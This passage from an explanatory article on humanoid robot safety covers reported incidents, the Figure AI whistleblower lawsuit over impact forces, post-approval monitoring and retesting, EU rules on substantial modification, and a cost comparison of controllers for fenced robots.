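The same newspaper report mentions two public incidents without such barriers, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers say they know of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid. Their statement is weak evidence of safety without a record of how many hours the robots have spent near people, excluding hours behind Plexiglas. If 1,000 robots had each worked 2,000 hours beside people without a serious injury, the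 upper bound on the rate would be 1.5 serious injuries per million hours.

Brad Porter, whose company Cobot makes wheeled robots with arms, wants people to keep the risks in perspective because his robots move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip. That is a sound argument about squeezing, but a 100 kg robot moving at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s has 98 J of kinetic energy, so its brakes and person detection matter more than its grip. Wei Ding of Noble Machines points to a benefit that contact limits do not capture, which is that robots can keep people out of danger by working near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery in their place.

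Critics focus on what demonstrations leave out. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that provides data services for AI, told Koetsier that homes combine children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. He considers humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in collecting and learning from failures. He also thinks a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. iMerit has a commercial interest in more data collection, but Cass is right about demonstrations, because a smooth one is a single trial under conditions the maker chose.

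### The Figure lawsuit

A dispute at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, shows how much a safety decision depends on measurements outsiders can check. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a California federal court on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots.

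Gruendel's complaint alleges that the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" in impact tests and struck with 20 times the force at which pain begins. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel also estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. Gruendel says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, cut a gash about 6 mm deep in its steel door and narrowly missed an employee.

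Other allegations concern Figure's procedures. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (DDG, 2025), a law firm's summary, lists allegations that the company had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses and removed a safety feature because of its appearance. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025), a blog post about the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly dropped a certification for the emergency stop and let employees stand near robots without the required barriers.

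Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a positive review weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025. When Kalil wrote, Figure had not yet filed a legal response. These are allegations and a denial, not court findings.

The published force figures are hard to interpret. In the study of 40 men described earlier, pain began on average at 24 to 107 N, depending on the body part, so twenty times the pain threshold is roughly 500 to 2,100 N. Fracturing an adult skull generally takes about 2,000 N or more, so twice that force is at least about 4,000 N. The two claims are consistent only if Gruendel used a higher pain threshold, such as the 280 N transient limit for the hand, or if they refer to different tests. The accounts don't give the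 body part, measuring device, sampling rate or filter. With those details, an outside engineer could repeat the test, and the court would have less need to choose between two people's descriptions.

Even if Gruendel's figures are right, they would show what the robot's hardware can do, not how often its controller does it. The hardware's capability is still what matters for a risk assessment unless a safety-rated function limits the robot's speed or force. Figure has since introduced the Figure 03, which would need its own measurements.

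### Monitoring and renewed testing

After approval, someone has to check that the robot still behaves as it did in the tests. Useful records include protective stops, filter interventions, peak forces, dropped parts and near misses. A near miss such as the alleged refrigerator punch causes no injury, so it can easily go unrecorded unless the company collects reports of near misses.

The engineer should set the alarm levels in advance. If a robot averaged one protective stop a week during validation, five or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in 270 weeks. A week like that is a good reason to take the robot out of service and look for a worn sensor, a new batch of parts or a change in how people work around it.

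Changes to the robot also reopen parts of the decision:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same rated limits | Policy trials, and a check that the limits still work |
| New tool | Risk assessment, contact tests, stopping distance, policy trials |
| Heavier workpiece | Contact tests, stopping distance, a test of the grip |
| Higher speed or force limit | Contact tests and separation distance |
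| New bench or layout | Search for clamping points, sensor coverage, policy trials |

A retrained policy needs relatively little new contact testing only if the original tests covered every motion the limits permit. If the engineer tested only the motions the old policy made, none of those tests are valid for the retrained one.

Under the continuous learning that Cass recommends, each update may fix a failure but also produces a controller without a test record. A robot that updates every week would never collect enough trials to support a strict bound on its violation rate. Rated limits make frequent updates easier to manage because the evidence for them does not depend on the network's weights. A company can also collect failures continuously but release new versions only a few times a year, after a fixed set of tests.

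Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan may count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrains a purchased robot on its own data should therefore agree with the supplier beforehand on which changes the original assessment covers.

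### When only hardware is at risk

If a fence keeps everyone away from the robot, a violation can damage only equipment and products. The acceptable violation rate then depends on how much violations cost compared with avoiding them.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 insertions a day and exceeds its force limit in 1% of them. One violation in ten ruins a cable worth €30, so violations cost €3 each on average, or €30 a day. A more cautious controller reduces the violation rate to 0.1% but completes 5% fewer insertions. If each lost insertion costs €0.80, the slower work costs €40 a day, which is more than all the damage from the faster controller, so the factory should keep the faster one.

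The answer changes if one violation in 100 also destroys a €2,000 force sensor. Each violation then costs €23 on average, of which €20 is for sensors. The faster controller causes €230 of damage a day, whereas the cautious one costs about €62 a day, including lost production.

The calculation should use the upper bound on the violation rate if the factory could not easily recover from a bad result. It also has to include damage that nobody notices at first. A cable with cracked insulation may cost far more in a customer's machine than on the bench, and if it could give someone an electric shock, repair cost is not the only concern.

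Opening the fence's gate has to trigger a rated function that stops the robot, and the fence has to withstand a thrown part or a falling robot. Maintenance workers sometimes have to enter, so the risk assessment for people still applies to cleaning, repairs and clearing jams.
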